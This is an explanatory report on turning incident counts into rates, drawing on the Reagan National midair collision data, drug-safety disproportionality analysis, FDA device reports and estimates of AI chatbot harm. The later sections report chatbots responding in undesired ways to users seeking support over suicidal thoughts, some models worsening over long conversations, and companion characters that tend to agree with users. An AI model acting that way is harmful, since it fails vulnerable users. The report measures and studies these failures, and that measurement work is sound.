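The Army's near-miss system held no reports from the area, although military helicopters made 79% of helicopter flights on the nearby routes.

Most of the 4,681 encounters a year were probably not near misses. Controllers often let pilots keep clear of each other by eye, and radar doesn't show whether they were doing so. The passes within 500 feet make a fairer comparison, because the FAA treats a pass that close as a near midair collision. The four reporting systems in the table received only about 29 reports a year, some possibly of the same event, against 67 such passes on just two routes. The periods differ, but most of these passes seem to have gone unreported.

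The investigators also had a denominator. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial flights made 944,179 takeoffs and landings at the airport, and radar recorded 15,214 of the wider encounters. The NTSB first published both figures in the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025), an urgent report six weeks after the crash. The rate is

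$$\frac{15{,}214}{944{,}179} \approx 1.6\%$$

or one encounter for every 62 takeoffs and landings. In 85 of the encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and less than 200 feet vertically. That is about one for every 11,000 takeoffs and landings, or 0.009%. (The final report gives 0.004%, apparently by mistake.)

The denominator shows that close encounters were routine at this airport. The planes were landing in 96% of them, and roughly half of all operations are landings, so there was one encounter for about every 32 landings but only one for about every 800 takeoffs. The helicopter route ran beneath the approach to one runway. A helicopter at the maximum permitted height over the river's eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal descent path.

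The 1.6% rate lacks a baseline. To know whether it was unusually high, the FAA would have needed the same figure for other airports, or for this one in earlier years, but it had no standard definition of a close encounter to calculate them with. Even for this one airport, the estimates that investigators received conflicted at first, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026).

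One rate that did allow a comparison was falsely reassuring. Collision-avoidance systems issued 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7, which ranked the airport 114th of 257. But these systems don't issue commands to a descending plane below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 300 feet. Flights were a suitable denominator, but the count of commands left out encounters in the airspace where the planes and helicopters came closest.

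### Why the data did not prevent the collision

Before the crash, the FAA had the radar data but didn't routinely count the close encounters in it. One of its automated systems flagged risky encounters for staff to review, including 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers, who were mainly checking for rule violations, classified none of the 874 as near midair collisions. PSA Airlines had no access to the radar counts, and the Army neither asked the FAA for data nor collected its own from its helicopters.

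People who worked at the airport had recognised the danger without having a rate to go by. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group that included tower controllers proposed moving or removing the route. The FAA did neither, and it also rejected the group's request to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart because it used that word only for places on the ground. In *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades*, Christie (2025) found at least 15 reports since 1991 of planes and helicopters flying alarmingly close to each other. In April 2024, an airline pilot told ASRS about passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers hadn't mentioned, and suggested better separation.

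The reports had identified the cause, and the data needed to calculate a rate existed. A published rate might have made the controllers' proposals harder to dismiss, but the FAA could have acted on the proposals without it. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and keep a public database of them, which would at least let outsiders notice another airport with the same problem.

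### What carries over to AI

Researchers can use AI incident databases, as they use ASRS in aviation, to find kinds of failure and the conditions that lead to them. Estimating rates requires measuring use and harm separately, through surveys or system logs. For example, researchers could ask a random sample of people how often they had sought medical advice from a chatbot and how often they had later found it to be wrong. The survey would have the same problems as NAOMS if it didn't link each wrong answer to a particular product and kind of question, or if it relied on people to diagnose errors they couldn't recognise.

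AI has no close equivalent of the people who report to ASRS. Pilots and controllers are trained and know what a normal landing looks like, so they usually realise when something has gone wrong. Most people harmed by AI are members of the public, and some never learn that AI was involved. The engineers who build and monitor the systems are closer to pilots, but they would need the kind of legal protection ASRS offers.

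Aviation is also far more standardised than AI use. Landings are similar enough that counting them makes sense, and radar can measure the distance between two aircraft in feet. Chatbot conversations range from recipes to suicide, so harms per conversation would be an even less meaningful average than accidents per hour across airliners and private planes. AI incident rates need separate denominators for separate uses. AI also needs a definition of a near miss, which is harder to write for bad advice than for the distance between aircraft, and aviation hasn't fully agreed on a definition even for that.

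The most important difference may be who holds the logs. The FAA is a public body, and anyone with the right receiver can pick up the positions that aircraft broadcast. Logs of conversations with AI systems mostly belong to the companies that run the systems. These logs are better than radar in one way, because they can contain the whole exchange, while a radar track doesn't show whether two pilots could see each other. A company could search its logs for dangerous answers that nobody had reported, much as the FAA's system searches for close encounters. But it usually wouldn't learn what the user did next, so it could count dangerous answers more easily than injuries.

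An organization that has the logs may still not do the counting or publish the result. The FAA left its radar data unused, and NASA withheld its survey partly to protect the business of airlines it didn't own. An AI company would have more reason to withhold a failure rate, because the rate would be for its own product.

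## How drug safety monitoring finds signals in reports without usage data

Drug regulators face much the same problem as the editors of AI incident databases. They receive millions of reports of harm, but the reports don't show how many people took each drug without trouble. Regulators still get useful warnings by comparing the reports about one drug with those about others. They can then test a warning with data on how many people took the drug.

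### Reports of suspected reactions

Clinical trials are often too small and too short to reveal every side effect, so regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug reaches the market. Under spontaneous reporting, doctors, patients and manufacturers submit reports when they suspect that a drug has harmed someone. Regulators deliberately set a low threshold for reporting. For example, the European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks people to report a suspected side effect even if it is unclear whether the medicine caused it.

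The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) processed about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases before it began merging them in 2026. The World Health Organization's global database, VigiBase, held almost 40 million reports at the end of 2024, not counting suspected duplicates, according to *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025).

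The FDA warns in its *Drug Adverse Event Overview* that these reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence of these events", meaning how often they occur among people who take the drug. The FDA doesn't receive a report of every harm, and it doesn't require proof that the drug was the cause. A patient and a manufacturer may both report the same event. In $C = E \times h \times p$, the FDA knows $C$ only roughly and doesn't know $E$, $h$ or $p$.

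To estimate $p$, researchers search intensively for drug reactions in a group of patients, then check how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries, which yielded 43 estimates. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. That range is too wide for a standard correction. If a drug has 100 reports, the true number of reactions would be about 560 if 82% went unreported and 5,000 if 98% did.

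Doctors report serious reactions more often than other reactions, but in the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median unreported share was still 85%. The reporting rate also does not seem to be fixed, even among severe skin reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels off, of which only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. The same review notes that at one Australian centre, about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had been reported.

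### Comparing reports with other reports

Disproportionality analysis is a way to find warnings in these data without knowing how many people took each drug. It checks whether an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Here is an invented database of 10,000 reports:

| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | $a$ = 20 | $b$ = 180 | 200 |
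| All other drugs | $c$ = 100 | $d$ = 9,700 | 9,800 |

Liver failure accounts for 10% of the reports about drug X and about 1% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{20/200}{100/9{,}800} = 9.8$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. Drug X has 20 reports of liver failure for every 180 of something else, and the other drugs have 100 for every 9,700:

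$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{20/180}{100/9{,}700} \approx 10.8$$

A ratio of one would mean that liver failure made up the same share of drug X's reports as of the other reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds in common use. One rule flags a drug and an event if there are at least three reports of the pair, the PRR is at least 2, and a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance, is at least 4.

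The method works without usage data because usage cancels. Each cell of the table is a recorded count, so each equals exposure times harm rate times recording probability. The same people took drug X in cells $a$ and $b$, so their number drops out of $a/b$, and the number who took other drugs drops out of $c/d$. This leaves

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{h_a/h_c}{h_b/h_d} \times \frac{p_a/p_b}{p_c/p_d}$$

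where the subscripts refer to the cells.

Some reporting biases also cancel out. Suppose drug X is new and doctors are twice as likely to report anything that happens to a patient who takes it. Then $a$ becomes 40, $b$ becomes 360, and both ratios stay the same. Reports sometimes peak in the first 18 months after a drug's approval, a pattern known as the Weber effect, though Cutroneo and colleagues note that it doesn't hold for all drugs. Such a peak makes the raw count an unreliable measure of danger but can leave the ratios unchanged.

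The result is the relative risk of liver failure, $h_a/h_c$, divided by the relative risk of everything else. A drug that made every kind of harm ten times as common would have a ratio of one for all of them, and the analysis would flag nothing. A drug with unusually few other side effects would look worse than it was. Cutroneo and colleagues report that researchers comparing these ratios with relative risks from proper studies have found only weak to moderate correlations. They also cite a review of 100 published disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug had caused harm.

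### Shrinking ratios that rest on a few reports

Big databases contain thousands of drugs and thousands of kinds of event, so most combinations have few reports or none. A single report of a rare event with a rarely used drug can produce a huge ratio by chance.

Statisticians deal with this by comparing the number of reports with an expected number. In the invented database, 2% of all reports concern drug X and 120 reports concern liver failure. If the two were unrelated, about 2% of the 120, or 2.4 reports, would mention both. The database has 20 such reports, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 20/2.4, or 8.3.

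Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, give an example in which one report arrives and the expected number is 0.01. The raw ratio is 100. A Bayesian analysis begins instead with a prior belief that most ratios are somewhere near one, and lets the data pull the estimate away from it. With the prior that Tan and colleagues use, the calculation amounts to adding half a report to both numbers:

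$$\frac{1 + 0.5}{0.01 + 0.5} \approx 2.9$$

The ratio has shrunk from 100 to about 3. The same calculation for drug X and liver failure gives 20.5/2.9, or about 7.1, not far below the raw figure of 8.3. Estimates based on very little data thus shrink much more than well-supported ones. This protects against flukes but not against biased reporting, because bias can produce many reports.

### Publicity and lawsuits

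Publicity about one particular side effect does not cancel. Suppose a television programme covers drug X and liver failure, and 20 people report cases that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Now $a$ is 40 and drug X has 220 reports:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{40/220}{100/9{,}800} \approx 17.8$$

The ratio has nearly doubled, from 9.8 to 17.8, although no patient's risk has changed. The programme raised $p_a$ without changing the other three recording probabilities.

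Drug safety researchers call this notoriety bias. According to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled in France after warnings about it in 2001, possibly because health professionals had learned to look for it. If so, some of the new reports were probably of real reactions that doctors would previously have missed, and the higher count was closer to the true number. It would still have been wrong to conclude that the drugs had become more dangerous.

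Lawsuits can also have the opposite effect and hide a signal. If lawyers file 800 reports about drug X and another injury, such as tremors, then $b$ rises from 180 to 980. Liver failure falls from 10% of the drug's reports to 2%, and its PRR drops from 9.8 to 1.96. That is just under the usual threshold, so the standard rule no longer flags liver failure, even though all 20 cases are still in the data.

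*FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes an analysis in which two FDA officials classified 65% of the 27,918 reports about metoclopramide, a drug for gut problems, as related to litigation. The officials screened the whole database with and without such reports and found 209,198 signals. About 90% appeared both times, but about 4%, or more than 8,000 possible warnings, appeared only after the officials removed the litigation reports. The most common of these involved kidney disease. The officials were responding to *Effect of Lawyer-Submitted Reports on Signals of Disproportional Reporting* (Rogers, Sarpatwari and colleagues, 2018), a study of two drugs that found no meaningful distortion of known signals. The two results are compatible, since most signals appeared with or without the litigation reports.

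Reports about other drugs can hide a signal as well. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of it, which raises the expected number for every other drug. Fusaroli and colleagues found 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis for the antidepressant venlafaxine by 2003, when the expected number was 23. After they removed the reports that involved statins, there were 14 against an expected 6. This made the signal detectable in 2003, seven years before the ordinary analysis picked it up.

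### Testing a signal with denominators

A high ratio is a reason to look further. Experts usually begin by reading the reports to see whether the timing makes sense and whether something else could explain the harm. There are formal scales for judging single cases. To find out how large the risk is, experts also need data on people who took the drug and were not harmed.

Health records supply the usage data that reports lack. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative, for example, uses insurance claims, which show who received a drug whether or not anything went wrong. *Comparing Data-mining Algorithms Developed for Longitudinal Observational Databases* (2013) describes a British database of more than two million patients and 120 million prescriptions. One method it tests compares how often an event appears in a patient's records in two periods, relative to the expected frequency. Health records are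 especially useful for common conditions such as heart attacks. A doctor who sees a heart attack in a 70-year-old has little reason to suspect a drug, so the case may never lead to a report.

People who take a drug differ from people who don't, which complicates comparisons between them. VigiBase has 167 reports of stroke with insulin, against 114 expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. When Fusaroli and colleagues restricted the comparison to reports that listed diabetes, they found 81 reports of stroke with insulin, against 166 expected, and the signal disappeared. Researchers who use health records have to make the same kind of adjustment.

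Observed-against-expected analysis is one of two other methods that need less data. It starts from the background rate, which is how often the event occurs in a population whether or not people use the product. Investigators multiply that rate by the number of people exposed and by the length of time in which a reaction could appear. This gives the number of cases they would expect by coincidence, which they compare with the number observed.

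Self-controlled designs compare each person with themselves. Suppose 100 people had a seizure during one year, and each of them took a certain drug for 30 days of that year. If 20 of the seizures happened during those 30 days and 80 during the other 335, the rate ratio is

$$\frac{20/30}{80/335} \approx 2.8$$

Seizures were 2.8 times as frequent on the drug as off it. This design doesn't need a comparable group of people who never took the drug, because each person's genes, income and long-standing illnesses are the same in both periods. It works best for sudden events and short exposures. It can still give a wrong result if something else changed at the same time, for instance if people started the drug because they were already getting worse.

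### A true signal and a false alarm

The first rotavirus vaccine went through nearly all of these steps. US regulators licensed RotaShield, an oral vaccine for infants, in August 1998. By July 1999 the national vaccine-reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, in vaccinated infants. Most had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by then, and before the vaccine existed about 51 in every 100,000 infants a year had gone to hospital with the condition. The number of cases to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose was therefore

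$$1{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{7}{365} \times \frac{51}{100{,}000} \approx 15$$

The observed figure did not exceed the expected one, but it included only reported cases, while the expected figure covered all cases. If even half the cases had gone unreported, the true number was well above 15. That month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors temporarily stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

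Trudy Murphy and colleagues at the CDC then measured the risk without relying on spontaneous reports. They searched for cases in 19 states and compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who hadn't. In a self-controlled analysis, the condition was about 29 times as common 3 to 14 days after the first dose as at other times. Their results, published in 2001, implied one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, a rate that could not have been calculated from the 15 reports that first raised the alarm.

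A much stronger signal, linking autism to the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), was a false alarm. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report that mentioned both. In 1999 there were 42, against an expected 0.4. Shrinkage does not remove this signal, because adding half a report to each number still leaves a ratio of 47. Fusaroli and colleagues attribute the surge to a fraudulent paper, since retracted, and the publicity around it. Reports of autism also became disproportionately common for other vaccines.

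Studies with denominators settled the matter. In one published in 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children and found that autism was slightly less common among those who had received the MMR vaccine, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 15 reports about RotaShield indicated a real danger and the 42 about MMR did not, although the number of reports alone would have suggested the reverse.

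### Building the table for AI incidents

In a table of AI incidents, the rows would be AI systems and the columns would be kinds of harm. An analyst could then check whether self-harm makes up a larger share of incidents for one company's chatbot than for its competitors' chatbots. The companies' usage figures, which outsiders rarely have, would cancel out of this comparison. Comparing chatbots with all other AI systems would be much less informative. That group includes self-driving cars, whose incidents include crashes, so the ratios would mostly reflect what the products are for.

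Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this kind for an AI incident database. People who want AI governance to learn from medicine have focused on getting more reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, argues for a system that lets both developers and users report harms. Abraham and colleagues drew their six phases from disease surveillance, a different part of medicine.

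The most basic obstacle is that AIID and AIM contain only harms that involve AI, so the bottom row of the table ($c$ and $d$) has to come from other AI systems. If every chatbot doubled its users' risk of self-harm, a comparison among chatbots would give a ratio of one. Drug databases have the same weakness, as Tan and colleagues point out, since everyone in them took a drug. But a drug database covers thousands of products, most of them unrelated to any given harm, so reports on those products provide a rough baseline. AI incident databases lack such a baseline because editors select each case for the AI's suspected role in that particular harm.

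Publicity is also a bigger problem for AI incident databases, because most incidents reach them through the news, whereas a doctor can report a drug reaction that no journalist has heard of. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, cautions that people may report conspicuous events such as suicidality more readily than others. This presumably applies even more to chatbots. If journalists are particularly interested in suicides that involve one well-known chatbot, its ratio will rise as drug X's did after the television programme.

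The counts are also small. AIID's six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts for 2025 would be split among several chatbots, some of which would have fewer than the minimum of three reports. Shrinkage would correctly prevent anyone from reading much into such small counts. Larger counts can come from a single search, such as the one through Kosovo's local news, and that search would raise the expected number of political deepfakes for every system in the table.

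Finally, the categories for products and events have to mean the same thing from one report to the next. Drug regulators code events with a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, although coders don't always use it consistently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that AI has no standard classification of incidents. A drug's active ingredient also stays the same for decades, whereas developers may alter an AI system every few weeks while keeping its name. An analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm* found that even among radiology devices that use AI, 44.9% had received software updates.

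### AI in the US device-report database

Medical devices come closest to a real test, because the FDA's device-report database, MAUDE, covers devices with and without AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices.

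Two products accounted for 594 of these, or 63%. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples and the other is a blood glucose monitor for home use. Babic and colleagues do not conclude that either is unsafe. Nobody knows how often people used them compared with other devices, and their manufacturers may report more diligently than others.

Many reports lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger for AI devices than for devices in general:

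| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location matters because an AI system that performs well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. If reports omit the location, nobody can use them to check whether failures cluster in particular places.

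The recorded outcomes were often unreliable too. The AI devices had 857 reports in the FDA's malfunction category, 84 in injury and 2 in death. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, but one death was reported as unrelated to the device, and nothing in the other report indicated that the device had played a part. In one event counted as an injury, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

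These figures allow a rough disproportionality calculation, which Babic and colleagues don't make. Malfunctions were 90.88% of the reports for AI devices and 77.05% for other devices, so the PRR for malfunctions is 90.88/77.05, or about 1.2. If all the remaining reports were of injuries or deaths, those made up 9.12% and 22.95%, a PRR of about 0.4. These ratios don't show that AI devices are safer, because the comparison group includes stents and hip implants, which can injure a patient directly, while much medical AI analyses images or samples. A fairer comparison would be between AI software for reading scans and older software for the same job.

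A lack of reports is not reassuring either. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. For 826 of them, they found nothing in either MAUDE or manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, about half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. The search may have missed some relevant reports filed under other names. Of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, 8 had been recalled, so the reports do seem to carry some information. However, part of the link between reports and recalls is to be expected, because manufacturers use safety notices to announce corrective actions.

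Some failures of medical AI would not show up in reports even if everyone reported diligently. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have the disease. An 80% chance leaves room for a healthy patient, so no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, and no doctor would have a reason to report one. Only someone who has all 100 predictions and knows which patients were ill could see the error.

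## Exposure data that could turn AI incident counts into rates

For most uses of AI, nobody publishes the exposure figures needed to turn incident counts into rates, and it is often unclear what should count as one opportunity for harm. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Researchers have started to estimate exposure from partial data, which is sometimes enough to show whether a rate is rising or falling.

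### Choosing a unit of exposure

Santoro suggests three possible units for AI in medicine:

- a model output, which is any prediction, risk score or warning that the system produces, even if no clinician sees it
- an AI-assisted decision, in which the system recommends something and a clinician responds
- a patient encounter, which is any visit or hospital stay during which an AI system is running

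Suppose a hospital links AI to harm in 40 patients a year, two years in a row. The only change between the two years is that the hospital sets its software to update every patient's risk scores twice as often.

| Unit | Number in year 1 | Harm rate in year 1 | Number in year 2 | Harm rate in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 4,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 8,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| AI-assisted decision | 50,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 50,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
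| Patient encounter | 20,000 | 1 in 500 | 20,000 | 1 in 500 |

In the first year, the rate for the same 40 harms is 200 times lower per output than per encounter. In the second year, the rate per output halves although patients are no safer, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that drop.

Patient encounters are the easiest of these to count from existing records, but a stay in which AI made the diagnosis counts the same as one in which it did something trivial. If a hospital added a harmless AI scheduling tool to all its other visits, the number of encounters involving AI would jump and the incident rate would fall.

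AI-assisted decisions are probably the best unit for harms that happen when a clinician follows bad advice. Most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. But this unit doesn't suit every failure. For example, if a system fails to warn anyone about a patient with sepsis, there is no recommendation and so no decision to count. The natural unit for that failure is a patient with sepsis whom the system monitored.

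The unit of exposure depends on the harm. It should be an occasion on which that harm could have happened, and the number of such occasions shouldn't change for reasons unrelated to risk. The harms and the occasions must also come from the same systems, places and dates, a requirement that NASA's pilot survey didn't meet.

Figures on how many organisations have adopted AI rarely meet these conditions. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but calculating a rate of discrimination requires the number of applicants whom AI helped to screen, which employers and vendors don't have to disclose. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem with wrongful arrests after false face matches. Nobody keeps a national count of police face searches, so they estimated the share of US jurisdictions that use the technology, which rose from 25% in 2023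 to 27% in 2024. Over the same period, police searches on one commercial service doubled. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to determine whether the rate of wrongful arrests had changed.

### Asking a question that can be answered with numbers

Mengesha and colleagues begin with what they call a monitoring question, which has four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. Their question about chatbots, slightly shortened, is:

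- Subject: among conversations between US users and chatbots
- Opportunity: in which users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- Risk event: in how many does the chatbot encourage such thoughts or behaviour, or fail to discourage them
- Timeframe: per calendar year?

The subject and the opportunity define the exposure $E$, and the risk event defines the harm. The analyst then estimates $E$ and the total number of harms, $H$, for two periods. Unlike the recorded count $C$, $H$ includes harms that never reached a database. The harm rate $h$ in each period is $H/E$.

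Each estimate falls into one of four tiers, depending on the evidence behind it:

1. The analyst reads the number from an authoritative source, such as a platform's transparency report.
2. The analyst combines partial sources. For example, multiplying a census figure by the share of survey respondents who had encountered a scam gives a rough number of people exposed to it.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
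4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The rate gets the confidence level of the weaker of its two estimates, so a precise count of harms can't make up for a guess about exposure.

The analyst also gives each number an uncertainty factor, $u$. An estimate of 4 million with a factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between 2 million and 8 million. There is no formula for choosing $u$. A computer then draws many possible values for the four quantities and calculates two trends from each draw:

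$$\Delta E = \ln\frac{E_2}{E_1} \qquad\qquad \Delta h = \ln\frac{H_2/H_1}{E_2/E_1}$$

The logarithms make a doubling and a halving equal in size and opposite in sign. A trend between −0.05 and 0.05, or roughly 5% either way, counts as flat. Other combinations fall into four "trajectories":

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

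If either trend is flat, the draw counts as unclassifiable. A question with too little evidence to estimate either trend is unclassifiable from the start.

Mengesha and colleagues interpret the label "mitigating" as a sign that safeguards are working, but the rate would also fall if many new users brought easier problems. The label also doesn't measure the amount of harm, which they point out can be large and growing in the mitigating category, as it was in their chatbot case.

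### The chatbot estimate, step by step

No company publishes the conversation counts needed for the chatbot question, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated them from other figures. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% of them were in the US. The researchers divided the number of US users by OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main AI services to estimate weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from 34 million to 243 million over the period.

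OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every chatbot and every week, which gives about 51,000 conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. The weekly figures add up to the totals already mentioned, about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

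For harm, they used OpenAI's ratings of how its models responded in such conversations. From these they estimated that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. Multiplying by the number of conversations gives about 2.4 million undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. (They count one per conversation.) The change in the rate is

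$$\frac{h_2}{h_1} = \frac{4/2.4}{12/4} \approx \frac{1.7}{3} \approx 0.56$$

The rate fell from 60% to 33%, even though the total rose. The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7 (about 1.8), but its answer of 0.55 is nearly right.

With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. In the underlying draws, the rate falls by more than the flat band about 82% of the time and rises by more than it about 14% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues subtract the 14% from the 82%, divide only the difference among the four trajectories, and count the rest as unclassifiable. They do this to avoid sounding confident when a rise and a fall are almost equally likely. The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that the rate fell. The same inputs give a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 1.7 for the ratio of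 the two rates.

The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of undesired responses. If the 0.15% figure were double the true value throughout, both totals would be doubled too, and the rate would stay the same. Errors in the number of users mostly cancel in the same way. The fall in the rate therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's ratings of its own models.

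### How far the chatbot result can be trusted

Applying those ratings to every company sounds like the weakest step, but the direction of the trend survives a fairly harsh test. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's share of traffic had dropped to about 60%. Suppose the other 40% of conversations in 2025 took place on chatbots that hadn't improved at all, and still gave undesired responses 60% of the time. The overall rate would be

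$$0.6 \times 33\% + 0.4 \times 60\% \approx 44\%$$

which is still 0.73 of the 2024 level. The other chatbots would have had to respond badly in every single conversation to keep the rate at 60%.

This test assumes that people in distress choose chatbots in the same proportions as everyone else, which may not be true. Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Such platforms are popular with teenagers, and their characters tend to agree with users. Most of the high-profile suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate estimates for teenagers and for these platforms.

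The ratings have problems even for ChatGPT. They come from conversations that OpenAI calls "challenging", and models probably do better in ordinary ones, so 60% may be too high an average. OpenAI gave no ratings for models older than GPT-4o, and the estimate uses GPT-4o's rating for the months before its release. Some users may have chosen a model other than the default. Some models also get worse as a conversation goes on, and in several of the reported suicides, the person had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

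Two features of the 0.15% figure suggest that 12 million is too low. The figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the monitoring question covers anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which is a larger group. It also counts users rather than conversations, and some users have several such conversations a week.

Rare events are easy to overcount. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show the signs a company is looking for, and a program that scans conversations finds them all but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 2,500 users per million, about 1,000 of them false alarms, and the company would report a rate of 0.25% instead of 0.15%. A small change to the program could therefore change the reported rate a lot even if users' behavior stayed the same. Running the old and new versions on the same conversations would show how much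 of a reported change came from the program.

The yearly totals, which grew from 2.4 million to 4 million, also don't show that the weekly number of undesired responses rose until the summer of 2025 and then fell sharply. Under the assumptions above, chatbots gave about 31,000 undesired responses a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within one period.

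Finally, the rate of undesired responses can change without a similar change in the number of injuries. If most injuries followed very long conversations on a few companion apps, the rate of undesired responses across all chatbots could halve with little reduction in injuries.

### Weaker substitutes for use

Deepfakes have no equivalent of the 0.15% figure because no one records how many fakes people make, how many people see them or how often a fake could do damage. Abraham and colleagues instead used the popularity of the software, measured by stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars of eight major deepfake projects and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, assuming that people gradually stop using old tools. A project that gained 10,000 stars two years ago and 6,000 this month would count as 11,000.

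In Abraham and colleagues' statistical model, the expected number of deepfake incidents grows in proportion to this index, with an adjustment for Google searches. Incidents rose above the expected level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed above it for the remaining 43 months of data. The result held when they changed how quickly the weight given to each star declines.

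That check doesn't show whether stars track use. A programmer can star a project and never run it, and one fraudster can use it a thousand times. People who make deepfakes with a commercial app leave no stars. If users moved from open-source tools to such apps, the index would level off while use kept growing, and the risk per use would seem to rise. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools. This is a much weaker claim than the one they could make about harm per mile driven for self-driving cars.

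In a broader attempt from the insurance field, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sought a measure for generative AI similar to road deaths per mile. Their paper, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, builds two indices, each set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages AIID entries, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on access to models, with double weight on the spending.

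By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. When Trout and colleagues left out one data source at a time, the fall ranged from 69% to 89%. When they left out two at a time, the rate still fell in 35 of 36 cases. In the other case, the incident index contained only company figures, which included little data for 2023.

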